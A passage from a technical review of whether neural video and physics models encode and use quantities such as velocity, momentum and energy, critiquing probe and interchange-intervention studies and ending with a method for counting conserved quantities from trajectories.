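| Rolling: mass | 0.96 (+0.68) | 0.90 (+0.54) | 0.94 (+0.37) |
| Rolling: momentum | 0.93 (+0.45) | 0.90 (+0.40) | 0.85 (+0.33) |
| Rolling: kinetic energy | 0.89 (+0.34) | 0.87 (+0.32) | 0.78 (+0.25) |
| Collision: total momentum | 0.74 (+0.24) | 0.76 (+0.54) | 0.58 (−0.01) |
| Collision: total kinetic energy | 0.79 (+0.15) | 0.79 (+0.17) | 0.73 (+0.19) |
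| Flight: gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* supports the result for velocity. Linear probes on the best layer of each of three video generators recovered the initial velocity of a thrown ball in simple two-dimensional animations, with R² of 0.88 for a small version of Wan and at least 0.99 for the other two. The study did not probe momentum. Much of the other work on physics in video models, including *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026), tests whether probes can tell possible events from impossible ones, which does not require recovering the value of any physical quantity.

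### Reading from the tokens around the ball

The scores in the table come from the tokens inside a disk centred on each ball, with 1.5 times the ball's radius. Each token is the vector for a single patch of the clip. In the single-ball scenarios, the disk contains only 1–2% of the tokens, yet averaging over the whole picture gave Wan scores of just 0.78 for speed and 0.13 for gravity.

Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the networks combine information from the whole clip and store the result near the object. Their best evidence is for gravity, which cannot be determined from a single frame. Probes for gravity at a single time slice scored 0.41–0.81 on the networks' activations, compared with 0.07–0.12 on the clean compressed video.

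In the collision clips, tokens from before the impact also carried information about a ball's speed afterwards. For Wan, they gave 80% of the score from tokens after the impact. The network receives a noisy version of the whole clip, including the later frames, so this isn't evidence of forecasting.

Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from how the disk is placed. Kneifl and colleagues position it using the ball's true location in every frame, and activations can vary with location in the picture. The choice of tokens could therefore reveal the ball's path even if the network had not computed its motion. They tested for this with a decoy disk that followed a mirror image of the path. The decoy still gave some information about direction, and they acknowledge that tracking may leak information. The real disk scored substantially higher, so the leak is unlikely to explain the whole result.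 Repeating the test with an untrained transformer and the same moving disk would measure the size of the leak.

The leak matters most at the highest noise level, where the video's amplitude is about a hundredth of the noise's. The input baseline was at chance there, but probes could already read the rolling ball's motion accurately from Wan and CogVideoX. Kneifl and colleagues interpret this as the networks constructing physical information. But the first frame doesn't show how the ball will move, so the information must have come from the faint video signal or from the placement of the disk. The layers can only have made that information easier to read. The baseline is a weak test of how readable it was in the input, because it is only a linear probe on averaged inputs.

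Another useful baseline would be the network's own estimate of the finished video. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, the layers' apparent advantage for balance disappeared when they were compared with this kind of baseline. The clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls. Early in generation, a probe given both a layer and the estimate reached an R² of 0.43 for the fall rate in one model, compared with 0.35 for the estimate alone, and the gain faded in later steps. Gravity is therefore a good candidate for the same test in a video model.

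### Momentum from size plus speed

A ball's size determines its mass in these simulations. Averaged over the whole picture, Wan's activations predicted mass with R² = 0.96, but the input already predicted it with 0.93. The gain in the table is much larger, at 0.68, mostly because the disk grows with the ball. Its average always contains about the same mixture of ball and floor, which hides the ball's size and lowers the input baseline for mass from 0.93 to 0.28.

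The sampling ranges show how much this matters for momentum. Radius varies evenly from 0.06 to 0.12 metres, so mass varies by a factor of eight, while speed varies independently by a factor of four. For p = mv, with averages m̄ and v̄,

Var(p) = v̄² Var(m) + m̄² Var(v) + Var(m) Var(v).

The three terms make up about 65%, 27% and 8% of the variance. Mass alone predicts momentum with R² = 0.65, and a weighted sum of mass and speed reaches 0.92. Only the last 8% requires multiplying them. Wan scored 0.93 and CogVideoX scored 0.90. For kinetic energy, the best sum of a function of mass and a function of speed reaches about 0.86, compared with 0.89 for Wan and 0.87 for CogVideoX.

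Wan may still encode some of the product. The readings of mass and speed from Wan are slightly imperfect, which would lower the expected scores for a sum to about 0.89 for momentum and 0.83 for kinetic energy. But the evidence for the product would then be only a difference of 0.04 to 0.06 in R² on 200 videos.

The gain over the input also shrinks with a fairer baseline. Mass can be read from the whole-picture average of Wan's input with a score of 0.93, and speed can be read from the disk with a score of 0.84. A baseline that combined the two would score about 0.65 × 0.93 + 0.27 × 0.84 = 0.83 for momentum, which would reduce the network's advantage from 0.45 to about 0.10.

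### Total momentum in a collision

A rolling ball's momentum stays constant because its velocity does. The collision is a better test, since each ball's momentum changes while the total does not. Size alone also can't explain the score here, because the target is a vector and the direction a ball is moving can't be inferred from its size.

However, with the masses and speeds that Kneifl and colleagues sampled, the sum of the two balls' velocities before impact, unweighted by mass, already predicts total momentum with an R² of about 0.7. The disk readout, which averages the two balls' disks, scored only slightly higher, at 0.74 for Wan and 0.76 for CogVideoX.

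Averaging over the whole picture raised these scores to 0.82 and 0.90, although it made speed readings worse in the rolling clips. The scores may have risen because a larger ball covers more tokens. If each token encoded only its ball's velocity, the average would weight each velocity by the ball's visible area. Area grows with the square of the radius and mass with the cube, so the area-weighted sum would predict total momentum with an R² of about 0.97. So the probe could score well even if no token encoded mass or momentum.

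The test also does not show that the encoded total stays constant. Kneifl and colleagues average the activations over the whole clip before fitting this probe, so it gives one value per video. A more direct test would fit the probe to tokens from before the impact, apply it to tokens from after the impact and compare the two values.

### New scenes and steered directions

After the adjustment of scale and zero point described earlier, probes moved to new scenes had a median R² of 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. Momentum transferred less well than speed. For example, when a checkerboard replaced the wooden floor, the R² for Wan was 0.63 for momentum and 0.88 for speed. Probes on the whole-picture average had a median R² near zero for every scene change except replacing the ball with a soda can.

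The cans partly test whether the momentum probes rely only on size, because all the cans have the same radius and their momentum depends only on speed. The adjusted probes still scored 0.83 for Wan, 0.57 for CogVideoX and 0.58 for Open-Sora, so they must respond to speed as well as size. But a probe that added speed and size, rather than computing momentum, would also pass this test.

Kneifl and colleagues also tried to change the generated motion by altering activations. On 52 random seeds that normally produced a ball rolling left, pushing the activations towards "right" reversed the ball in 45% of cases for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX and 31% for Open-Sora. Pushing them in the opposite direction never made a ball roll right. Steering worked only with a separate vector for every token, whereas the probes that scored well for other quantities used averaged activations. The researchers did not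 manage to steer momentum or energy.

### A test with hidden mass

To separate momentum from visible size, an experiment could use balls that look identical and draw their masses and speeds independently. Each ball would then hit the same reference ball, of mass M, at rest and head-on. If no energy is lost, a ball of mass m and speed v sends the reference ball off at

v′ = 2mv / (m + M).

The reference moves off at speed v when a ball of equal mass hits it, and at 1.5v when the ball is three times as heavy. The two speeds are therefore enough to infer the hidden mass.

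A second set of clips would end before the impact and so contain no information about mass. On these, a momentum probe should score no higher than speed alone allows. The clips themselves have to be cut, because the early tokens of a full clip can contain information from later frames. The probe should also have a separate target, (m − m̄)(v − v̄), which isolates the part of momentum that a weighted sum of mass and speed cannot reproduce. The input baseline would need both speeds, since momentum can be calculated from them.

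Parts of this design already exist. *IMPULSE* (2026) describes PokeWorld, a test of whether world models encode hidden mass, drag and contact stiffness when visually identical objects are pushed. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* used real videos of objects with laboratory-measured masses from 0.1 to 270 grams. It trained small networks to exchange messages based on features from V-JEPA 2, a video encoder, and to compare the objects' masses. After the study removed the part of mass that volume could predict, the comparisons were still 80.1% accurate. Tests for momentum could use the same correction.

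### Speed before direction in video encoders

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied when different parts of velocity become readable. They probed V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict the features of hidden patches, and VideoMAE-v2, which learns to predict their pixels. Their main dataset has 392 short clips of a ball moving in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. A second dataset shows the ball accelerating from rest.

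Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from early layers, but could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through. Early layers contained signals about direction, but these were scattered over many patches. In the 24-layer large V-JEPA 2 model, direction became readable from single patches between layers 7 and 8. In the generators that Kneifl and colleagues tested, probes could read direction from the first few layers, though these probes used a disk that followed the ball.

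Every ball in this dataset has the same size and a mass of 1 kg, so the results can't show whether the encoders represent mass. They imply that kinetic energy is readable earlier than momentum. Kinetic energy here is v²/2, and a linear function of v explains about 96% of its variance over the seven speeds. Momentum also depends on direction.

Joseph and colleagues estimated how many dimensions encode direction by fitting a probe, removing the dimensions it used, and repeating this until the probes failed. They had to remove roughly 40–50 dimensions at about a third of the model's depth and up to 80 near the output. These counts may be too high because, with only about 300 training clips and 1,024 coordinates, each probe finds the relevant dimensions imprecisely, so removing them leaves some of the signal behind.

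Changing the encoded direction also required many dimensions. When Joseph and colleagues used 20 probes to steer the activations towards a target direction, the average error of a separately trained probe fell from 83° to 12°. With one to five probes, it stayed above 50°. They measured the effect with another probe, not with the model's predictions, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the encoded direction. If momentum is encoded as redundantly as direction, testing whether the model uses it would be difficult, because removing a single probe's dimensions would leave most of the information in place.

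## If energy can be read from a model, does the model use it?

A model that receives a pendulum's angle and angular velocity can predict the next state without using the energy, even if a probe recovers the energy almost perfectly. Showing that a trained model does ignore the energy is harder, because researchers have to change the energy signal inside the network and check whether the prediction changes. The main experiments of this kind are less conclusive than their headline numbers make them appear.

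### Four criteria for use

In 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding whether a transformer computes its answer by way of a particular quantity:

1. A probe can recover the quantity from the hidden states.
2. Models that encode the quantity better also predict better.
3. The quantity explains most of the variance in some hidden state.
4. Changing the quantity's encoding changes the output in a predictable way.

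They regard the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence.

They developed the criteria on the 25 small transformers that infer the slope w of a line. To test the fourth criterion, they used their reverse probe to generate the hidden state for w = 0.5, inserted it into each network and checked whether the predictions now followed a line of slope 0.5. The edit worked fully in 4 of the 25 models, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. In models that stored w², some of the edited predictions followed a slope of −0.5 instead, as expected, since w² is the same for 0.5 and −0.5.

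Kantamneni and colleagues then trained transformers on a frictionless mass on a spring. The next position and velocity equal the present ones multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix, whose entries depend only on the spring's frequency and the time step. When they replaced a hidden state with one generated from this matrix, 18 of 25 models still predicted better than guessing. When they generated it from either of two rival numerical methods, 11 of 25 did. Beating a guess is weak evidence, but changing the time step used to generate the hidden state also shifted the predictions as expected. The evidence was much weaker with friction. The matrix explained at most 16% of the variance in the hidden states, compared with 78% without friction, and they reported no intervention.

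These results show how a quantity can meet the early criteria without being used, but they don't show whether the models use energy, because the matrix describes the spring and not its current motion. Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial hidden states from the matrix alone, and probes for the two rival methods scored about as well on these as on the real ones. Energy could be a by-product in the same way. The more accurately a model encodes angle and angular velocity, the better it will predict and the more accurately a flexible probe will recover energy from it, so energy can meet the first two criteria whether or not the model uses it. The third criterion is too strict for energy, because a model of a pendulum has to keep both state variables and energy alone can't explain most of the variance in both, so the intervention is the remaining test of whether the model uses energy.

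### Swapping the energy of two states

Liao and Cao applied this kind of intervention to conserved quantities in July 2026. They fit a ridge probe for the energy and scale its weights to a vector û of length 1. They then run the network on two states, a target and a donor, and give the target's hidden state h the donor's value along û:

h′ = h + (û·h_donor − û·h) û.

Everything at right angles to û stays the same. The network finishes its computation from h′, and researchers record how much its output changes. This method is called an interchange.

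The interchange is repeated for many random donor-target pairs. The transfer correlation τ is the correlation across pairs between Δφ, the donor's energy minus the target's, and Δg, the change in the output. τ should be close to 1 if the output follows the transplanted energy and close to 0 if the output does not depend on it. Two controls repeat the procedure, one with a probe fitted to shuffled energies and the other with a random direction.

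The table gives τ for two outputs, the model's own prediction of the next state and an estimate of the conserved quantity from a network or added readout trained to produce it. All the networks except Poseidon-B have fewer than 100,000 parameters.

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, output trained on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
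| Pendulum, recurrent network | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Electrical oscillator | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Kepler orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Wave on a 32-number grid | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

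Poseidon-B is a pretrained model with 158 million parameters that predicts fluid flow and similar systems. Liao and Cao tested it on 512 simulated flows.

Liao and Cao conclude that a model does not use decodable energy when it predicts the next state, but that energy becomes "load-bearing" when the training target depends on it. However, τ, in the last column, varies a lot even between systems with the same physics. The central-force and Kepler systems obey the same inverse-square law, and the probe for angular momentum scores 0.99 in both, but τ is 1.00 in one and 0.35 in the other. Liao and Cao describe the Kepler system as chaotic, which would be surprising, since two bodies that attract each other in this way have regular orbits. The difference in τ must come from the sampled states or from the networks.

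### A rule based on the output's algebra

Linear momentum was an exception to this pattern. Swapping the total momentum of two bodies joined by a spring strongly changed the next-state prediction, with a reported τ of −1.02. For the wave, the reported τ was −0.71.

Liao and Cao explain this with a rule about how the conserved quantity relates to the output. Total momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities, which are part of the next state. The direction that encodes momentum therefore overlaps with the directions that produce the output, and any edit along it changes the prediction. They call such cases confounded and exclude them from their main claim. Energy and angular momentum involve squares or products of the output variables, so on average they have no linear part in the output, and the rule predicts a τ near 0.

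In their main test of the rule, Liao and Cao kept the two-body system and the momentum P but trained an output to produce asinh(P), a curve that rises with P and flattens for large values. The transfer correlation changed from −1.02 to +0.60. They call this their cleanest control because only the algebra of the output changed.

But the task changed as well. The original network predicted the next state of both bodies, whereas asinh(P) depends only on the momentum, so a network trained to output it has to compute P or something equivalent. A cleaner test would be to train the network to predict asinh of each body's velocity separately. The outputs would then contain the same information as before, but momentum would no longer be a weighted sum of them.

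The label "confounded" is also debatable. If a model predicts velocities, and raising the momentum encoded along a direction raises the momentum of its prediction, then the model uses that direction in the ordinary sense. The test can't show whether the model treats momentum as a conserved quantity or only uses the velocities to compute its output.

### A complete swap could also score zero

A simpler explanation for the rule is that the transfer correlation can't detect the use of energy in a next-state prediction. Liao and Cao measure the prediction "projected onto the invariant-sensitive output coordinate". Suppose this coordinate is the pendulum's predicted angular velocity, and the interchange replaces the whole hidden state instead of a single direction. This alters the prediction as thoroughly as any interchange could, because the network now predicts the donor's next state. Over a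 short step, the output changes from about ω to about ω_donor.

The transfer correlation would still be zero. For independently drawn pairs, the covariance of ω_donor − ω with E_donor − E is twice the covariance of ω with E. A pendulum has the same energy at ω and −ω, so that covariance is zero if both directions of motion are equally common. The same argument applies to the predicted angle. It also applies to the angular momentum of an orbit and the energy of a wave, because reversing the sign of every position and velocity leaves both unchanged.

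A complete swap would give a τ of about 1 for an output trained on energy, and a strong correlation for linear momentum. So it would reproduce most of the pattern in the results, except the minus signs for momentum, regardless of what the networks do internally.

This objection assumes that the output coordinate is the same for every state. If Liao and Cao instead chose it separately for each state, following the gradient of the energy, a complete swap could give a clear signal. They explain that energy has no linear part in the output, which suggests that they used a fixed coordinate. They also acknowledge that the next-state verdict measures how far a quantity "leaks into the output coordinates", not whether it is useful.

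On the pendulum, they also swapped subspaces of 5 and 16 dimensions and found effects no larger than for random directions. If this network had 16 hidden units, like the pendulum network in another of their tests, the 16-dimensional swap replaced the entire hidden state. The null result would then show that the measure does not detect even a complete swap.

To fix this, the researcher can compute the energy of the predicted next state, E(θ̂, ω̂), before and after the edit, and correlate the change with Δφ. A complete swap would then score close to 1. Reporting the overall size of the change in the prediction would also help, because a correlation near zero doesn't show that the prediction stayed the same.

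### An energy output must depend on an energy signal

The other half of the contrast, the high τ for an output trained on energy, is close to guaranteed. Suppose that the added readout is linear and has the same weights w as the probe. The interchange changes its output by

w·(h′ − h) = w·(h_donor − h),

which is the difference between the two energies as the probe estimates them. If the probe is accurate, τ is close to 1, and the result only repeats the probe's R².

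The guarantee is weaker for a nonlinear readout or a separately trained network, because either may use a different copy of the energy from the one the probe found. That may be why some values are as low as 0.31. A high value is still a useful positive control, since it shows that the edit can change an output that depends on energy. It does not show that changing the objective made the model use a previously unused signal, because the added readout is computation that the next-state model did not have.

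Liao and Cao reply that they can also find the direction without a probe. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a pendulum network that outputs energy, and one feature had a correlation of 0.84 with energy. Removing that feature disturbed the output seven times as much as removing a random one. This result supports the claim that the network's energy output depends on an identifiable energy feature, but it does not test the next-state model, which is the subject of the disagreement.

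### Numbers that do not agree

The −1.02 for momentum can't be a correlation, because a correlation can't be below −1. It may well be a regression slope. If the probed layer feeds directly into a linear output, swapping the momentum should change the predicted momentum by the full difference, which gives a slope with a magnitude of about 1. This wouldn't explain the minus sign, and Liao and Cao report the same result elsewhere as −0.69 and −0.71.

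The Poseidon-B results have a similar problem. A slope and a correlation computed from the same pairs always have the same sign, but in two of the four layer-by-layer results they have opposite signs. All the values are close to zero, so the mismatch doesn't overturn a finding, but it suggests that the reported τ is not always the correlation that Liao and Cao define.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on how Liao and Cao estimate it. The pendulum's +0.97 is at the top of a wide range. What they call a conservative estimator gives 0.17 for the same condition (95% interval 0.06 to 0.28). For angular momentum under a central force, the figure falls from 1.00 to 0.73. Liao and Cao reply that the sign and significance are what matter, and the evidence on that point is good, since both effects reach p = 0.0033, the smallest value a test with 300 shuffles can give.

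The most consequential discrepancy is in the probe score for the wave, which the results table lists as 0.99. Liao and Cao say that presence stays high while only use varies. But according to their appendix, the 0.99 comes from the network trained on energy. The next-state network scored 0.13, as mentioned earlier, so the wave is not a case where a probe can read energy that the model doesn't use.

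The low score makes sense, because the next state of this wave is a fixed linear function of the present state. A network can predict it with nearly linear features, and these don't correlate with a sum of squares. The electrical oscillator is linear too, yet its score in the table is 0.99. It would help to know which of its two networks produced that score, and likewise for the other systems.

Liao and Cao treat the 0.13 as further support, concluding that the objective affects whether a network encodes energy as well as whether it uses it. That conclusion is reasonable, and the comparison behind it doesn't depend on the transfer correlation. But it differs from their main claim, which is that the same direction in the same representation changes from unused to used.

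### Redundant copies hide use

Even with a better output measure, an interchange along one direction can miss a quantity that the model uses. Suppose a network holds two noisy copies of the energy, and the noise variance is nine times as high in the second as in the first. The most accurate probe gives the copies weights of 0.9 and 0.1. An interchange along the probe's direction changes the second copy by 0.1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 12%, of the intended amount. If a later layer depends only on that copy, the model's output hardly moves, even though the model depends entirely on energy.

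Liao and Cao measured this effect in pendulum networks trained to output energy, which must use it in some form:

| Hidden units | Probe R² | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

They attribute the fall beyond 16 units to redundancy, because wider networks spread the energy over more units. They also report that the rest of the network undoes between 76% and 99.9% of an edit's effect within one step. They therefore treat their positive values of τ as lower bounds, but the values near zero are lower bounds too. A τ of 0.06 in Poseidon-B, which has 768 features at the probed layer, is weak evidence that the model doesn't use energy, since τ can fall to 0.19 in a 64-unit network that certainly does use it.

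Research on language models suggests the same caution. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to affect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a main circuit first and finds that components that had seemed unimportant then matter. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like a backup responding to damage is often a component that opposed the signal all along and opposes it less when the signal shrinks. On either account, the output after an edit depends on how the rest of the network reacts as well as on how important the edited part is.

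### The probe may find the wrong direction

A probe looks for the direction that predicts energy best, which need not be the direction that the network uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out why the two can differ. If the hidden states are described by uncorrelated directions, a ridge probe gives each direction the weight

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n),

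where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations barely vary can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance. Swapping two states along such a direction changes almost nothing, because their values there are nearly equal.

One study tested this on a language model, Llama-2-7B, using people's years of birth. It swapped the encoded year between two people and measured how far the predicted decade was from the donor's. An unpenalised probe fitted its own data best, but editing with it left the mean squared error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. A ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a method that searches directly for the most effective direction reduced it to 6.4.

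Testing on held-out data identified the bad probe in Llama, but not in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet intervening with it had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention.

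Liao and Cao use a ridge probe but choose the penalty by how well the probe decodes. This tends to favour small penalties because their simulations have no measurement noise, so some of their next-state probes may have pointed in ineffective directions. The high τ for energy outputs only partly addresses this concern, because a readout trained on energy may depend on directions that the next-state computation does not use.

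*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) gives two separate requirements for an edit. It should change the target quantity completely and leave other quantities alone. An edit that changes nothing meets only the second requirement. For the pendulum, a researcher could check the first by fitting a second, nonlinear probe on separate data and applying it to the edited hidden state. If that probe still recovers the old energy, the edit is incomplete, and an unchanged prediction wouldn't show whether the model uses energy.

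### Poseidon-B and Walrus

Liao and Cao also swapped the total velocity in one direction at the bottleneck of Poseidon-B, a kind of U-Net. A linear probe recovered this total with R² = 0.998, but swapping it barely affected the prediction. The prediction contains the whole velocity field, so information about the total velocity must reach the output by a route that the edit evidently failed to control. The edit could have missed kinetic energy in the same way.

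Liao and Cao attribute the null result to the many nonlinear layers between the bottleneck and the output. Another possible explanation is that the U-Net's shortcuts carried details of the flow past the bottleneck. Closer to the output, swapping the total velocity did change the prediction, with a τ of 0.36 and a slope seven times that of a random direction. Swapping kinetic energy there still had no effect, but such an effect might not show up in a next-state output, for the reason given earlier.

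Editing the activations of Walrus, the physics model in which researchers searched for enstrophy features, changed the flows it predicted. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) averaged its activations over swirling flows and over smooth flows, then took the difference between the two averages. Subtracting this difference just before the decoder removed vortices from a swirling flow, and adding it produced vortices in a smooth one. Other differences computed the same way made fluids mix more or less, and made a simulation run faster or slower.

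This doesn't conflict with the null result for Poseidon-B, because the edit to Walrus contained a separate value for every channel, position and time, so it could change the pattern of the flow directly. Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus then simulates a physically consistent response or only makes the output look more swirling. Measuring the kinetic energy and enstrophy of the steered flows would help answer this. So far, the evidence that physics models can be steered covers visible features of the motion, such as vortices or the direction of a rolling ball (Kneifl and colleagues), but not conserved totals.

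### Edits to velocity do change forecasts

An intervention can work well when its target is a state variable that the model needs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a recurrent network with 192 hidden units on two colliding objects. They changed one component of one object's velocity in the simulator and recorded the resulting difference in the hidden state. From many such differences they built a small set of directions along which they could change the hidden state in a similar way, without showing the network the altered scene.

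They edited the hidden state once and let the network predict 12 further steps. When the edit used four directions, the forecasts followed the altered motion closely enough to pass the tests in two of three new training runs. Random edits of the same size failed in all three runs. In the development runs, one and two directions were not enough, and they did not test edits with three directions.

Two objects moving in a plane have four velocity components between them, and one set of directions had to cover all four. The result is therefore consistent with roughly one direction per component, and is not evidence that a single quantity needs four directions. Position edits failed the controls because the test could not show that their effect was specific to the intended change.

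The method is harder to apply to energy than to velocity, which can change while position stays the same. A pendulum's angle and angular velocity determine its energy, so editing the energy alone creates a hidden state that matches no real pendulum. The edit is informative only because the encoded energy then conflicts with the encoded angle and angular velocity, and the prediction shows which of these the model follows.

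### Varying the physics instead of the hidden state

Researchers who can vary the quantity in the simulated world can also test whether a model's forecast depends on it without finding a direction. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, did this in PokeWorld, the test with identical-looking objects mentioned earlier. They measured how much a model's forecast changed with an object's mass, drag or stiffness and divided this by the change in the simulator. A ratio of 1 means that the forecast changes with the property as much as the true motion does, and 0 means that the forecast doesn't change with the property.

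Extra training targets made mass and drag easier to decode from a model, but improved the model's use of them less. For mass, R² rose from 0.10 to 0.48, while the ratio for the effect of a push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23 and the error in the predicted effect did not fall. For drag, R² rose from 0.06 to 0.41 on one test, while the ratio reached only 0.12. On objects gliding freely, the model with extra targets encoded drag almost perfectly, yet it predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

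Another model's forecasts for gliding objects depended on drag almost exactly as they should, with a ratio of 1.04, although a linear probe recovered drag less accurately than a network trained directly on the observations did. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar mismatch in image models that count objects. Editing the middle layers changed the answer, even though probes could barely recover the count there. Probes could recover the count well from the object patches in the final layer, but editing those patches had little effect.

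Mass and drag stay constant throughout a trajectory, as energy does without friction, but they are not functions of the state, so they can vary while position and velocity stay the same. This makes Tan and colleagues' test easier to interpret than an energy swap. The test shows that a forecast depends on the property, but not where in the network the dependence arises.

### Does dependence predict generalisation?

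Liao and Cao argue that their measure matters in practice because it predicts which models will fail on new kinds of data. They trained twelve models on a task with a misleading cue that worked only on the training data. A probe recovered the relevant conserved quantity from all twelve with R² = 1.00, but six of them relied on the cue. On data where the cue no longer worked, those six had an accuracy of 0.14, while the other six scored 1.00.

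Liao and Cao call the difference between the two transfer correlations the deployment gap. It was about −0.13 in the first group and +0.66 in the second. Across all twelve models, the gap had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy, which they argue a tautology could not produce.

The gap distinguishes models that the probe can't. If it had no relation to accuracy, it would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking all six successful models above all six failures. The 0.97 correlation adds little to that evidence. The models form two groups with almost no variation in accuracy within either, so any measure that differs between the groups will correlate strongly with accuracy.

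The link is also unsurprising, because a model that relies on a shortcut doesn't depend on the conserved quantity and fails when the shortcut stops working. Scrambling the shortcut in the input would probably identify the same six models. A more demanding test would use models that predict motion, with a range of accuracies and no planted shortcut, and check whether the gap predicts their errors on new energies or over long rollouts.

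### Where energy could be worth using

Two results still hold despite these objections: the mathematical argument that a full-state model doesn't need energy, and the finding that the wave network encoded energy linearly only when its training target required it. However, the swaps do not yet establish that next-state models make no use of energy. Liao and Cao also acknowledge that researchers are least likely to find a model using a conserved quantity when it predicts from the full state.

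Models that have to infer velocity are better candidates for using energy, because a video model of a pendulum could carry forward the energy in place of the speed. At the bottom of the swing, a pendulum with E = 0.5 moves at a speed of 1, and one with E = 2 moves at a speed of 2. If the model uses energy, changing its energy signal from 0.5 to 2 at that point should double the distance it predicts for the next short step. If it carries velocity instead, only editing the velocity signal should change the prediction.

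The donor needs enough energy to reach the target's angle. A pendulum with E = 0.3 never reaches the horizontal, where potential energy alone is 1, so giving its energy to a horizontal target would create an impossible state. Many randomly drawn pairs produce such states, and a model's response to them is hard to interpret.

The long-context orbit models are also worth testing, because they receive no velocities and probes could read the orbit's size and shape from them. An experimenter could swap the encoded sizes of two orbits and check whether the predicted planet moves onto the new orbit. This would test whether the models use the conserved quantities to forecast or only encode them in a readable form.

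## Can the number of conserved quantities be counted without labels?

Conserved quantities can be counted without labels. A probe for energy, by contrast, needs the true energy of every trajectory, so researchers can use probes only for quantities they already know. Counting works because each conserved quantity confines a trajectory to a smaller region of state space. The dimension of that region shows how many conserved quantities there are but doesn't identify them. The method works well on clean simulations. Researchers have also measured the dimension of hidden states learned from video, but apparently no published study has used those states to count conservation laws.

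### One dimension fewer for each conserved quantity

If a state consists of d numbers and a trajectory fills a region of dimension s, the number of independent conserved quantities is

n = d − s.

A frictionless pendulum and a planet orbiting a fixed star in a plane both move along closed curves, so s = 1. This gives n = 2 − 1 = 1 for the pendulum and n = 4 − 1 = 3 for the planet, which matches the known number of conserved quantities for each.

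Two separate masses on springs have d = 4, a position and a velocity for each. Suppose one oscillates √2 times as fast as the other. Because √2 is irrational, the two never return to exactly the same combination of phases, but over time they come arbitrarily close to every combination. The trajectory therefore fills a two-dimensional surface shaped like a doughnut's, and n = 4 − 2 = 2. The conserved quantities are the two energies. If the ratio were 3/2, the motion would repeat after two cycles of the slower mass, and the trajectory would be a closed curve with n = 3. The extra conserved quantity would be 3φ₁ − 2φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases of the slower and faster mass.

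The formula works only if the trajectory eventually comes close to every state that its conserved quantities allow. A damped pendulum doesn't meet this condition. Its trajectory is a spiral, which is one-dimensional, so the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1, although the only continuous conserved quantities are constants. With the friction used earlier (c = 0.1), neighbouring turns of the spiral are about a quarter of their radius apart. The turns are close enough together to look like a filled disc only near the rest point, where the count falls to the correct value of 0.

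### AI Poincaré

Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *AI Poincaré*, measure the dimension s from one long trajectory of each system:

1. They rescale the states so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1. If a direction's original variance is less than a thousandth of the largest, they count it as a linear conserved quantity and remove it.
2. They take a state on the trajectory and add random noise of size L in all directions.
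3. A small neural network, trained to undo this noise, pulls the state back towards the trajectory.
4. They repeat the last two steps thousands of times and measure how widely the resulting points spread in each direction. The points spread along the region that the trajectory fills, but hardly at all at right angles to it. A direction with less than 0.1/d of the total variance counts as a conserved quantity.

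The choice of L matters because the region is usually curved. After rescaling, the trajectory of a mass on a spring is a circle of radius √2. If the points spread along it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bend of the circle accounts for only 0.25% of their variance, well below the threshold of 5%. With a standard deviation of 1 it accounts for about 20%, and the method would miss the energy. If L is too small, on the other hand, noise in the data hides the shape of the region. A value of about 0.1 gave the right count for all five test systems:

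| System | State dimension | Time steps | Conserved quantities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 2 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Planet around a fixed star | 4 | 100,000 | 3 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Particle in a magnetic trap | 4 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Three bodies in a plane | 12 | 200,000 | 6 |

The counts were also correct from each of 100 random starting points on every trajectory. A single principal component analysis (PCA) of the whole trajectory, which finds the directions of greatest variance, did much worse. It found only the four linear conserved quantities of the three-body problem, because it can't measure the dimension of a curved region. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but has equal variance in two directions.

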